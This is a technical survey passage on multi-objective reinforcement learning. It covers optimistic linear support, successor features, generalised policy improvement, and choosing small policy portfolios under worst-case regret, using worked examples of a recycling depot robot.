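In 2022, Alegre and colleagues connected OLS to successor features. If we treat each feature as a separate objective, the vector of objective totals used in multi-objective research is ψ, so any method for learning one also learns the other. Their algorithm, SFOLS, is OLS with successor features. In the ideal case, each training run either finds a new policy for the cover or confirms a corner weight, so the number of runs is at most proportional to the number of policies in the cover plus the number of its corner weights. The depot with five sites needs four runs to find the policies and three to confirm corner weights.

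They restrict the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, and say this loses no generality because scaling a reward does not change which policies are optimal. Scaling justifies fixing the sum, but not excluding negative weights. If a reward penalizes both glass and metal, rescaling it does not make those weights positive. A designer who expects such rewards can add the negative of every feature. The restricted weights then cover all directions, but the number of features doubles.

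The restriction does no harm when every state has its own feature, as in the grid world of Zahavy and colleagues. Each ψ then sums to 1, so adding a constant to all the weights can make any reward non-negative without changing the ranking of policies. Alegre and colleagues show that for such features SFOLS finds the smallest set of policies that reaches every corner of the polytope of time shares, a problem that Eysenbach and others posed in 2022. The result is theoretical rather than practical, since there are as many features as states.

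The experiments in the 2022 paper support SFOLS over the worst-reward procedure for average performance. On the simulated arm with four targets, SFOLS reached its final level after five policies, while the competing methods had not matched it after 15. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem with ten policies in the cover, the agent recovered seven of them by combining the other three, which were trained, with GPI. However, the arm tests measured mean return over sampled rewards, so they do not show that five policies cover every reward there.

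Alegre and colleagues also cite a theorem by Roijers that extends the guarantee to imperfect training. If every trained policy is within ε of optimal for its own reward, the final set is within ε of optimal for every reward, but the theorem doesn't give the value of ε.

As in the worst-reward procedure, errors in ψ can make a copy of an old policy look new, so the designer needs to set a minimum gain for accepting a policy. In OLS, accepting such a copy can also create new corner weights, each of which requires another training run.

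### Choosing rewards by guaranteed gain

Poor training does more damage to the upper bounds. Suppose the designer at the depot with three sites has to cut short the first training run, on (1, 0), and it returns C instead of A. The second run finds B. OLS then treats 0.3 kg of glass per trip as the most any policy can collect. At the new corner weight, (0.714, 0.286), its upper bound is 0.443, although A would earn 0.671 there. The set already earns 0.3 there, so a designer who stops when the possible gain is below 0.15 would stop and expect a regret of at most 0.143. The true worst-case regret is 0.6, at (1, 0), which OLS has already removed from its list of weights to try.

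Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, replace the optimistic bound with a gain that the agent is sure to get. They use GPI, which picks the action in each state that scores highest under any member's action values and never does worse than the best member. Their algorithm, GPI linear support (GPI-LS), gives each corner weight the priority

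value of the GPI policy at w − value of the best member at w

GPI-LS then trains at the weight with the highest priority, starting from the best existing policy for that weight. It removes a weight from its list only when the training algorithm has met its own stopping criterion. In the example, (1, 0) therefore stays on the list. The action values of C already show that a trip to A brings more glass, so the GPI policy earns 0.9 and the priority of (1, 0) is 0.6. The next run trains on glass again and can find A.

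Unlike an optimistic bound, a guaranteed gain can be zero where a large gain is possible. For example, a better route may help only if the agent changes its actions in two successive states, and GPI may not detect the benefit of the first change. This limitation affects only the order of the training runs, since GPI-LS still trains at every corner weight before it stops. But low priorities don't show that the set is nearly complete, whereas they do in OLS when training is perfect.

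Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI-LS finds a cover in finitely many steps if its training algorithm returns optimal policies. If the policies are only within ε of optimal when training ends, the final set has a worst-case regret of at most ε. They also adapt an earlier bound by Barreto and colleagues to incomplete covers. If the members are optimal for the weights w₁, …, wₙ up to an error δ in their action values, the GPI policy's loss under any w is at most

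2/(1 − γ) · (r_max · min over i of ‖w − wᵢ‖ + δ)

where r_max is the length of the longest feature vector the agent can collect in one step. The bound shrinks as the trained weights fill the space, but it is loose. At the depot, take the three weights from the OLS run and no training error. Halfway between (0.467, 0.533) and (1, 0), the bound allows a loss of 0.68 after rescaling by 1 − γ. The optimal value there is 0.69, and the actual loss is zero because A is optimal.

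The 2023 experiments measured the maximum utility loss (the worst-case regret over the allowed weights) and the mean value over 100 evenly spaced weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, each method had only 4,000 learning steps per iteration. GPI-LS quickly reduced the maximum loss to near zero. SFOLS kept adding half-trained policies and converged to an incomplete cover. Envelope, a third method that trains on random weights, varied widely between runs and ended with worse results than GPI-LS.

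The results were similar in Minecart, where an agent controls a cart to collect two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. This problem has continuous states, and all the methods used the same neural-network architecture. GPI-LS again came close to zero loss, while Envelope learned most slowly over the first ten iterations but slightly overtook SFOLS at the end. These results test coverage better than mean return alone, because the mean can be good even when the set of policies works badly for one user.

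Alegre and colleagues also built GPI-PD, a version that learns a model of the dynamics and the features. It uses the model to generate simulated experience, concentrating on states where GPI would improve most on the current policy. Because the model predicts the whole feature vector, it can be used to train policies for any weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, the simulated experience further increased the gain per iteration.

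In the last test, a one-legged robot had to balance speed against jumping height. The competing method, PGMORL, trained a population of six agents and used ten times as many environment interactions, but reached a lower mean value than GPI-LS and GPI-PD. Part of the difference may come from the training algorithms. PGMORL used PPO, which discards its data after each update, while the other two used a version of TD3, which reuses old data. Nobody knows the full cover for this robot, so Alegre and colleagues could not compute the maximum loss.

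### How large a cover can become

OLS and its successors reduce the number of wasted training runs, but they can't return fewer policies than the cover contains. Suppose the robot serves m depots in turn and visits site A or B at each one. Every depot has its own prices for glass and metal, which makes 2m features. The best site at each depot depends only on the two prices there, so each of the 2^m combinations of sites is the unique optimum for some reward. The cover therefore needs 8 policies for three depots, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty.

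In the extreme case, every state-action pair has its own feature. For any deterministic policy, a reward can then be 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all other actions, which makes that policy optimal. Each of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies is therefore optimal for some reward. This is the worst case that Barrett and Narayanan give for their method.

The number of corner weights can grow even faster than the number of policies. With two features, a cover of 20 policies has at most 21 corner weights, including the two extremes. With six features, it can have thousands, because for d features the maximum grows roughly as the number of policies to the power ⌊d/2⌋. OLS may have to train at every corner weight before it can stop, and almost all of these runs would find nothing better than the policies it already has.

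Roijers and colleagues found that, on coordination problems, their method based on linear support was faster than one that passes whole sets between subproblems, but only for small and medium numbers of objectives. Their method could also compute an approximate cover in a fraction of the time needed for an exact one, which suggests that much of the exact computation yields only small improvements.

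*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of policies in a cover often grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper compares SFOLS with a new method that learns to combine its policies state by state and provably needs no more trained policies than the cover has. In the experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move a block, and the features were the distances to 2, 4, 6 or 8 target locations. Both methods had the same number of interactions per iteration, but the new one used half of them to learn how to combine policies.

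Over 15 seeds, the new method's lead in mean return widened as the number of targets rose. We would expect this if a fixed number of policies covers a shrinking share of the rewards. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not count the policies in the full covers, and a method that combines policies state by state may also gain flexibility from the extra features. Eight features are also few compared with the 24 that Zahavy and colleagues used for the simulated walker.

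## Keeping the set small

An exact cover can need far more policies than a designer can train, while optimizing worst-case value may produce one cautious policy that serves most users badly. A designer who can train only k policies wants to know the lowest regret that k policies can achieve, and which k policies achieve it.

### How many policies are enough

A small set of policies is enough for worst-case value even if every policy must be deterministic. Buchheim and Kurtz (2016), in *Min–max–min robust combinatorial optimization*, prove this for problems such as that of a parcel service that prepares k delivery tours and picks one each morning, when it knows the traffic. The planner chooses k solutions, an adversary chooses the costs, and the user takes the best of the k. The robot's problem is the same, except that it maximises value instead of minimising cost.

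The proof carries over to policies. If W is convex, a set's worst-case value equals the worst-case value of the best point in its hull, so the set only needs enough policies for its hull to contain y, the best point of K. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a d-dimensional convex region is a mixture of at most d + 1 of its corners. If y lies on the boundary of K, it lies in a face with at most d − 1 dimensions, so d corners are enough.

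Buchheim and Kurtz note that the best point can always be on the boundary in their problem. Multiplying y by a positive number multiplies its worst-case value by the same number, so y can move along its ray from the origin, in one direction or the other, until it reaches the edge of K, without lowering that value. Their solutions are vectors of zeros and ones, which never surround the origin, but successor features can surround it. If the origin lies strictly inside K and W is the unit ball, the best point is the origin itself, and d + 1 policies may be necessary. This happens when the second depot records each trip against its quota. A, B and C are then all needed to reach a worst-case value of 0, even though there are only two features.

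The bound is often well above the number needed. Buchheim and Kurtz tested knapsack problems, which involve choosing items of uncertain profit under a weight limit. With 750 items and profits restricted to an ellipsoid, the optimal sets had 15 solutions on average for the smallest ellipsoid and 243 for the largest.

No such bound holds for regret. A regret of zero can require every corner of K, however few features there are. To see what happens between one policy and all of them, suppose that K is a ball of radius R. The best policy for a reward w of length 1 is then the point Rw. If the user runs the policy trained for w′ instead, the loss is R(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between w and w′. For small angles this is about Rθ²/2, so one policy serves all rewards within an angle of √(2ε/R) at a loss of at most ε. Covering every direction in d dimensions with patches of that size takes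 a number of policies proportional to

(R/ε)^((d − 1)/2)

With two features and R = 0.5, eight evenly spaced policies leave a regret of 0.038 and sixteen leave 0.010. Reducing the regret to a tenth of its value multiplies the number of policies needed by about 3 with two features, 100 with five and 10,000 with nine. With the simulated walker's 24 features, the factor would be about 300 billion.

The ball is close to the hardest case, because Dudley, and Bronshtein and Ivanov, proved in the 1970s that the same exponent is enough to approximate any convex region by a polytope, up to a constant that depends on d. Using only deterministic policies requires at most d times as many, because each boundary point of K is a mixture of at most d corners. These are upper limits, and a K with few corners or long flat faces needs far fewer policies. But they explain why no method can guarantee both a small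 set and low regret for every linear reward in many dimensions. Methods that keep the set small restrict the rewards, allow high regret on some of them, or choose from a limited pool of policies.

### Why the best next policy can mislead

Greedy selection, which starts with the best single policy and keeps adding whichever one helps most, can miss the best set of k policies. At the second depot, with the unit ball as W and only deterministic policies, it first picks C, with a regret of 0.632, and then adds A, which lowers the regret to 0.539. The best pair is {A, B}, with a regret of 0.245, but the greedy method can't reach it because it never drops C.

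Greedy selection does have a guarantee when the goal is to maximize average value over a known distribution of rewards. This goal has diminishing returns, meaning that a new policy helps a set no more than it helps any smaller set contained in it. A classical theorem shows that, for such goals, greedily selecting k policies achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the largest improvement over a default policy that any k policies could bring.

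Worst-case regret does not have this property. Adding B to {C} leaves the regret at 0.632, because the worst reward is one where glass is valuable and B does not help there. Adding B to {A, C} lowers the regret from 0.539 to 0. A policy may not lower the regret until the set includes another policy that handles a worse reward, so a small gain from the latest addition is weak evidence that the set is nearly complete.

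Training on the worst reward has a similar weakness when the designer stops it early. At the second depot, if it starts from A, its first two policies are A and B. Together they have a worst-case value of −0.668, which is worse than the −0.424 of C alone.

### When a fixed size makes the problem hard

If the designer may keep d + 1 policies, finding a set with the best worst-case value is about as easy as finding optimal policies. Buchheim and Kurtz prove that their version of the problem takes polynomial time if one can solve it for known costs and optimise a linear function over the possible costs. They also give a simpler algorithm for practical use. This is the worst-reward loop, published about five years before the reinforcement-learning version. It ends by expressing the best mixture with at most n + 1 solutions, where n is the number of variables, and discarding the rest.

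For any fixed k, however, the problem is NP-hard. Buchheim and Kurtz prove this even when every vector of zeros and ones is a valid solution and the possible objective coefficients form a polyhedron. The polyhedron can include unlimited penalties for breaking a linear constraint, so the knapsack problem is a special case of choosing even one vector. They extend the result to larger k by converting the problem of choosing k solutions into one of choosing k + 1. The result also covers deterministic policies, since an agent that passes through n states with two actions in each has one policy for every vector of n zeros and ones.

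The problem is hard even for a simple set of rewards. Suppose a robot passes m stations in turn, and its charge is the only feature. At station i it can gain or lose aᵢ units, after an adjustment for discounting. The designer may prepare one deterministic policy, and W is the unit ball, which here is the interval from −1 to 1. The policy's worst-case value is minus the absolute value of the total change in charge. This is 0 exactly when the robot's gains and losses split the numbers aᵢ into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is easy with two policies, because one can always gain and the other always lose, so their hull contains 0. It is also easy if the single policy may be randomised.

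For small k, Buchheim and Kurtz suggest computing the best mixture of n + 1 solutions and keeping the k solutions with the largest weights. They compared this shortcut with an earlier exact method on shortest-path problems with uncertain road costs and 20 to 50 junctions. With k = 4, the shortcut took about a second, and its worst-case cost was on average 0.5% to 3.7% above the best known. In two hours, the exact method solved about half of the 20-junction problems with k = 4, and none of those with 45 or more junctions for any k above 1. The best known result on the larger problems may not be optimal, so the shortcut's gap from the optimum could be wider.

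The shortcut can also fail completely. In the paper's counterexample, the best mixture gives equal weight to n solutions, each of which is very risky without the others. Any k of them can be arbitrarily bad. The solution that selects nothing would have been fine, but it has no weight in the mixture, so the shortcut never picks it.

If the set of possible costs is not convex, even evaluating a given set of solutions can be hard. *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty* (2019) allows a limited number of costs to jump to their upper values, with nothing in between, and proves that computing the worst case for a given set of solutions is NP-hard. Its heuristics still came within a few percent of a simple lower bound on large problems. *Approximation Algorithms for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (2021)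 describes an exact alternative that collects worst cases one at a time and searches over ways to divide them among k solutions, much as Lutz and colleagues divide their MDPs. It also mentions a regret version of the problem.

### Deciding whether to train another policy

A designer can keep a set small by not training policies that could add little. In *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, Nemecek and Parr (2021) consider an agent that receives a sequence of reward functions and decides each time whether its stored policies are good enough. To decide, the agent uses bounds on the optimal value. The value of its best stored policy gives the lower bound, and the reward functions it has already solved give the upper bound.

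Suppose the agent knows the optimal values v₁, …, vₘ for the weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the new w is a combination Σ αᵢwᵢ with no negative αᵢ. For every policy,

w·ψ = Σ αᵢ wᵢ·ψ ≤ Σ αᵢ vᵢ

because no policy can earn more than vᵢ under wᵢ. Often several combinations give the same w, and a linear program finds the one with the lowest bound. Alegre and colleagues show that this program is the dual of the one that optimistic linear support uses, so both give the same number. The agent trains a new policy only if the gap between the bounds, divided by the lower bound, exceeds a threshold η.

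Suppose the agent at the second depot already knows policy A for the reward (1, 0) and policy B for (0, 1). The reward (0.6, 0.4) has an upper bound of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is 48% more than the 0.58 that A earns, so the agent trains and finds A again. The run adds nothing to the set, but it tightens later bounds. The reward (0.8, 0.2) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), so its upper bound is now (0.9 + 0.58)/2 = 0.74. A already earns 0.74 on this reward, so the agent doesn't need to train.

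Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in a grid where an agent collects objects on its way to a goal. The agent faced 1,573 combinations of 12 basic rewards in random order. With η = 0.1, it avoided about two thirds of the training runs. In a second grid with seven kinds of terrain, a threshold of 0.01 removed about a third of the stored policies. These savings help an agent that would otherwise train for every task, but they still leave more than 500 policies in the first grid.

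Much of that training was probably unnecessary. In the third environment, a simulated arm with 12 targets, raising η hardly changed the value of the best stored policy. The upper bound stayed high because few solved rewards were close to the new ones, and the agent could not tell whether a new policy would do better or the bound was just loose. Nemecek and Parr also assume that the policies' values are accurate. Undertrained policies would make the bound too low, as in optimistic linear support.

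The idea goes back to Parr's 1998 paper *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, which splits a large MDP into regions and stores several policies for each. The values at a region's exits correspond to the unknown reward weights. A linear program finds the exit values for which the stored policies may be furthest from optimal, and the algorithm adds policies until it can prove that the set is within ε of optimal for all exit values. Parr advises training slightly away from the point where two policies tie, because a policy chosen at the tie may be no better than the existing ones on either side.

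### Families of preferences with one parameter

The number of policies grows so quickly with d because rewards can differ in d − 1 independent directions. If the plausible preferences form a single curve, a short list can cover them. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* does this for decisions that affect N people or groups. Each has its own reward, and the policy-maker combines their totals x₁, …, x_N with the p-mean

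f(x, p) = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p)/N)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary average when p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the outcome of the worst-off as p approaches −∞. A portfolio is good enough if, for every p from −∞ to 1, some policy in it achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible f.

The algorithm moves through the values of p in increasing order, starting at p₀ = −ln N/ln(1/α). There the p-mean is at most 1/α times the lowest outcome, so the policy that is optimal for p₀ is good enough for every lower p. A line search then looks for a large interval over which the current policy remains good enough. Because the p-mean never falls as p rises, a policy whose value at a is at least α times the optimal value at b is good enough everywhere between a and b. The search repeatedly halves the range of candidates for b, using the stricter fraction √α for its intermediate tests. The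 next policy is the optimal one for the b it returns.

Each interval except possibly the last therefore ends where the optimal value has grown by a factor of more than 1/√α. Let κ be the ratio of the largest possible reward in a step to the smallest, which must be positive. The optimal value can grow by at most a factor of κ in all, so the portfolio has on the order of

ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. The number of people does not appear in this bound. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the argument allows 88 policies, and with α = 0.5 it allows 14. The experiments needed at most ten.

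The line search needed many more solved problems than policies, because each test requires the optimal value for another p. A heuristic that takes less computation solves one problem for each policy it adds. It estimates which interval between the chosen values of p has the worst ratio and picks its midpoint next. The table gives the worst ratio to the optimum over a grid of p values.

| Environment | Policies | Line search: ratio | Problems solved | Heuristic: ratio | Problems solved |
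|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 2 |
| Disaster relief | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 | 5 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 2 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 7 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 10 |

The disaster-relief task is to divide aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods, the health-call task is to choose which mothers in an Indian programme a health worker should phone, and the taxi task is to serve four routes fairly. In all three, the algorithm chose from a finite list of policies trained beforehand, so solving a problem meant evaluating those policies, with no further training. If each of the 144 problems in the taxi environment had required a training run, most designers would have preferred the heuristic, which reached 0.92 with ten runs.

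Choosing p at random gave a ratio of 0.89 for disaster relief with two policies, nearly as good as the line search, but only 0.65 for the taxi with ten. Imperfect training also affected the taxi results. A portfolio of eight policies reached 0.87 against a target of 0.9, and the portfolio of two was worse than the portfolio of one.

### Covering most users

Another way to use fewer policies is to leave out the hardest rewards. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, fix the number of policies K and a tolerated loss ε, and try to come within ε of the optimum on as many tasks as possible. Suppose the tasks are to run at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, each with a tolerance of 1. Two policies, running at speeds of 11 and 21, can handle the first four tasks. A method that has to include the fifth must either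 give it its own policy or train one policy on widely different speeds.

Ge and colleagues describe each task by a vector of parameters θ, such as the reward weights, and group the vectors before any training. They choose K representatives so that as many tasks as possible lie within a chosen distance ε of at least one of them. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in any parameter. They train one policy for each group. If the reward in a step changes by at most L times the distance in θ, a policy optimal for a representative loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) on any task within distance ε of it. At the depot, L is 1 and the values already include the factor 1 − γ, so the loss is at most 2ε.

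They prove that finding even one representative that covers nearly as many tasks as possible is intractable when the number of parameters can grow. For a small fixed number of parameters, they give a greedy algorithm. It draws a box around each task that contains every representative close enough to that task. It then picks the point that lies in the most boxes, removes the tasks that point covers, and repeats. Because coverage has diminishing returns, this greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best coverage, minus a sampling error. With many parameters, they replace the search with gradient descent on a smooth approximation.

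Sampling error makes the guarantee weak in practice. If three representatives could cover 95% of tasks, guaranteeing 56% coverage with 95% confidence would take about 52,000 sampled tasks. With the 100 training tasks used in the robot experiments, the method can't guarantee any coverage at that confidence. Distance between parameters is also only a proxy for regret. The weights (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) are far apart but have the same optimal policies, so a designer should at least rescale the weights to a common length before grouping them.

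The experimental results are better than the theory would lead one to expect. Ge and colleagues tested three policies on 100 new tasks in two simulated-robot problems, running at a target speed and walking in a target direction. After a short adaptation to a new task, the running robot's mean return was −54, compared with −138 for the strongest alternative, and the walking robot's was 22% higher than the strongest alternative's. They also used Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers, with 30 tasks for training and 20 for testing. These tasks differ in dynamics as well as rewards. They have no natural parameters, so the researchers used a language model to turn a written description of each task into 50 numbers. After 12,000 updates on the new task, the committee succeeded in 60% of episodes and the best alternative in 44%.

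Most of the alternatives are single policies, while the committee may use whichever of its three members works best, so some of this lead comes from having a choice. Comparing ways of grouping tasks is fairer because every version has three policies. Without adaptation, Ge and colleagues' grouping reached a success rate of 48%, compared with 33% for a Gaussian mixture model, 30% for k-means and 25% for random groups. The differences suggest it matters which tasks share a policy, although the Meta-World results come from few runs.

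Once there were enough policies to cover the training tasks, adding another left fewer tasks to train each one, and the policies generalised less well. Adding a policy to an existing set never raises regret, but here each change in the number of policies meant dividing the same training tasks into new groups, so the larger set did not contain the smaller one.

People choosing a set of language models must also decide whether to serve most users or all of them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) studies votes from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. A single ranking averages over groups that disagree, and the votes were more consistent within a language than across languages. Four to eight models were enough to serve most voters reasonably well.

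The paper treats the selection as a partial set cover. Each model covers the users for whom it is good enough, and the aim is to cover a required share of users with as few models as possible. The guarantee on the size of a set cover generally gets worse as the number of users grows. But if the sets of users have a simple structure, as measured by VC dimension, known algorithms give a bound that depends on the VC dimension and the size of the smallest cover rather than the number of users. The paper uses this bound to limit portfolio sizes for linear regression and discusses an extension to rankings.

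The result comes from votes on models that were already trained, so it does not show that four to eight training runs would produce an equally good portfolio. "Most voters" may also leave out speakers of a less common language, for whom another model might make a large difference. The guarantee of Kim and colleagues covers every weighting, so it includes every group of users whose preferences the chosen features can express. They describe the portfolio as a relaxed convex coverage set. Other methods for personalising language models estimate each user's weights from comparisons, but Kim and colleagues point out that such data is costly and noisy and that preferences may drift. Users of a portfolio can compare a few models directly instead.

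### How regret falls with size

Engelen and colleagues have measured regret against portfolio size most directly, but for uncertain dynamics rather than uncertain rewards. Their portfolio must contain a good policy for whichever environment is the real one. They prove that finding the best portfolio of at most k policies is as hard as deciding whether there are real numbers x for which a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real y. This hardness arises because transition probabilities multiply along a path, so it does not carry over to linear rewards with known dynamics.

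Their practical method does carry over. It divides the range of two uncertain parameters into 100 cells and computes the optimal policy for the middle of each. It then evaluates every policy in every cell, which gives each policy a profile of 100 regrets. Finally, it groups similar profiles with k-means and adds the policy closest to the centre of each group to the portfolio. With uncertain rewards, the cells would be regions of weights, and computing the profiles would require only the ψ vectors.

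Engelen and colleagues estimated the worst-case regret from 1,000 random environments for three drone problems and for the cooling of a data centre:

| Problem | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone grid | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Medium drone grid | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Large drone grid | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
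| Data centre | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

Adding the second policy reduces regret the most in every row. On the large grid, regret then barely changes until there are more than five policies, so further policies may still help after a flat stretch. The drops are also less impressive in absolute terms. With one policy, the data centre's regret is 14.28, only 0.7% of the 2,080 upper limit on its value. A random sample of environments can miss the worst one, so the true regrets may be higher.

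The paper also reports that its portfolios of every size, including those with one policy, beat the best single candidate on the three largest problems. A single policy from the same pool cannot beat the best one on the same measure. The reference figures come from a different calculation, which compares the value at the middle of a cell with the worst value within it, so the reported advantage shows little.

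In deployment, the agent does not know which environment it is in and has to find the best member by trying them. Engelen and colleagues used a bandit algorithm, which runs the member with the highest plausible return and updates its estimates after each trial. In the data centre, finding the best member took longer as the portfolio grew. With ten policies, only about half the runs had identified it after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each. By then the recommended policy was almost as good as the best one, so the errors were mostly between policies with similar returns. With linear rewards and a known w, the set-max rule identifies the best member at once, so a larger set causes no such delay.

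### Choosing k from a regret curve

A designer can combine these methods by training a pool of candidates first and choosing k from the regret that the best subset of each size would leave. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix W and bring all weights to a common scale. Decide how much regret is tolerable, or how much value an extra policy would have to add to be worth its cost.
2. Build a pool of perhaps 20 policies with optimistic linear support or a grid of weights. Keep every policy that the training produces, and record a limit ε₀ on the regret of the whole pool.
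3. For each subset S and each candidate with features x, maximise w·x − v over w in W and v, subject to w·ψⁱ ≤ v for every member i of S. The largest result over all candidates is the regret of S relative to the pool. Its true regret is at most ε₀ higher.
4. For each k, keep the subset with the lowest regret and plot that regret against k.
5. Choose the smallest k within the tolerance, or the k with the lowest sum of regret and policy costs.

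The third step needs no new training. Each calculation is a small linear program if W is a polytope, and 20 candidates have only 4,845 subsets of size four. For larger pools, the designer can fix a tolerated regret and use a set-cover method on a list of test rewards, but the list may miss the worst reward.

The depot with the five sites A, B, C, E and F gives a complete example. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, the two ways of choosing k policies compare as follows:

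| k | Best subset | Its regret | Greedy choice | Its regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 0.30 | E | 0.30 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.10 | E and A | 0.25 |
| 3 | A, B and E | 0.04 | E, A and B | 0.04 |
| 4 | A, B, E and F | 0 | E, A, B and F | 0 |

If each policy adds a penalty of 0.08 to the regret, the totals for the best subsets of one, two, three and four policies are 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.32, so the designer should keep two. On the greedy curve, the second policy lowers the regret by only 0.05. A designer who stopped as soon as an addition lowered the regret by less than the penalty would therefore keep only E, leaving a regret of 0.30, while A and B together leave 0.10.

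Choosing among thousands of subsets also favours policies whose estimates of ψ look better than they should by chance, so the designer should check the chosen policies on new episodes before discarding the rest.

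## Using the set on a new reward

After training and pruning, the designer gives the user a few policies. When a new reward arrives, the user finds its weights w, scores each policy by w·ψ, and either runs the best one or combines several. The regrets in the earlier sections all assume the set-max rule, which runs one policy from start to finish. Combining policies can achieve a much higher return with the same set, but the user must know more about each policy, and know it more accurately.

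### Finding the weights

Sometimes the user already knows the reward weights w, for example from a price list. Otherwise the agent can estimate them by ordinary least squares, because each step yields features φ and a reward r that satisfy the linear equation r = w·φ. Barreto and colleagues point out that this supervised problem is much simpler than evaluating every policy in the set from scratch under the new reward.

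To find d weights, the agent needs at least d steps whose feature vectors point in different directions. Suppose glass is worth 1 at the second depot and metal costs 0.5 to dispose of, but the robot knows neither price. A trip to C pays 0.15, which reveals only that the two prices add up to 0.5. More trips to C would not show which material is valuable. The smallest weights that fit are (0.25, 0.25), and with these the robot prefers A. A trip to A then pays 0.85 instead of the predicted 0.25, and the two payments give w = (1, −0.5).

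An agent that sees only its total reward for an episode can still fit w, because the total is also linear in the feature totals. Each episode gives one equation. If the agent sees no features, it has to try the policies in the set in turn, as the bandit algorithm of Engelen and colleagues does.

Alver and Precup tested regression on a reward that kept changing. In the grid with red and green items, their agent cycled through five rewards, spending 500,000 steps on each, and inferred w from data. It used the pair of policies they recommend, one for each colour, both learned beforehand. It adapted much faster than DQN, which learned every task with a single deep network and sometimes did very badly on a task it had already trained on.

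### Generalised policy improvement

Let ψⁱ(s,a) be the discounted feature average when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows member i. The action value under the new reward is w·ψⁱ(s,a). In each state, generalised policy improvement (GPI) takes the action

argmax over a, of max over members i, of w·ψⁱ(s,a)

By the GPI theorem of Barreto and colleagues, the resulting policy earns at least as much as every member from every state when the values are exact. If the agent uses GPI for one step and then follows the member with the highest score, it earns that score, which is at least what any member would earn from that state. The same argument applies in the next state, so using GPI for a second step, and then for every later step, cannot lower the value.

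GPI never does worse than the set-max rule, because the set-max rule picks one member by its average value over the starting states, while GPI matches or beats the best member for each starting state. GPI can beat every member by taking actions that none of them would take.

GPI is optimal at the second depot even with the cautious set {C}. If only glass has value, one trip to A followed by C forever is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, while C all the time is worth 0.30. The robot therefore goes to A, and since it faces the same choice on every trip, it keeps going there and earns 0.90. It finds the best site for every other reward in the same way, because a trip does not affect where it can go next. So C alone has a worst-case regret of 0.632 under the set-max rule and 0 under GPI. For the robot that serves twenty depots in turn, the exact cover has more than a million policies, but any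 one of them is enough for GPI.

Most tasks are harder, because an action usually changes what the agent can do next. Suppose a road now leads from the depot to a quarry, and the drive takes one step each way. The robot gets 0.7 kg of metal on the drive out, and it can return with either 2 kg of glass or a light load of 0.3 kg of each material. Policy C never drives out, and from the quarry it would bring back the light load. The worst-reward procedure would still stop at once if it started from C. The table shows C's successor features after each possible action, and weights under which that action scores highest.

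| Place | Action | ψ (glass, metal) if C follows | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Visit A | (0.36, 0.28) | (1, 0) |
| Depot | Visit B | (0.28, 0.35) | (0, 1) |
| Depot | Visit C | (0.30, 0.30) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Depot | Drive to quarry | (0.27, 0.34) | (−1, 0) |
| Quarry | Load glass | (0.47, 0.27) | (1, 0) |
| Quarry | Take light load | (0.30, 0.30) | (−1, 0) |

If only glass has value, the set-max rule earns 0.30 with this set. GPI goes to A every time and earns 0.90. The best policy drives to the quarry and loads glass, which earns 0.947. GPI misses it because it scores the drive as if C took over at the quarry and brought back the light load. If the agent estimated ψ for its new policy and applied GPI again, the drive would score 0.909, against 0.900 for A, but estimating ψ takes extra learning for each new reward.

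Barreto and colleagues let their agent continue learning in this way. In a space with four rooms, it had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal, and the values of the three object classes changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, it earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies without successor features. That method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-joint arm, the agent trained on four target positions and also improved on eight others for which it had learned no policy. These results show the value of reusing policies in general, but they don't isolate the advantage of GPI over the set-max rule.

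### What errors do to the guarantee

The set-max rule needs one vector ψ for each member. GPI needs each member's ψⁱ(s,a) for every state and action, including actions that the member never takes. Estimates for those actions are usually worse, and GPI takes whichever action has the highest estimated value.

If every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, the theorem guarantees that GPI falls short of the best member by at most

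2ε/(1 − γ)

An error of length e in ψ increases ε by at most e times the length of w, and an error of length e in w increases ε by at most e times the length of ψ.

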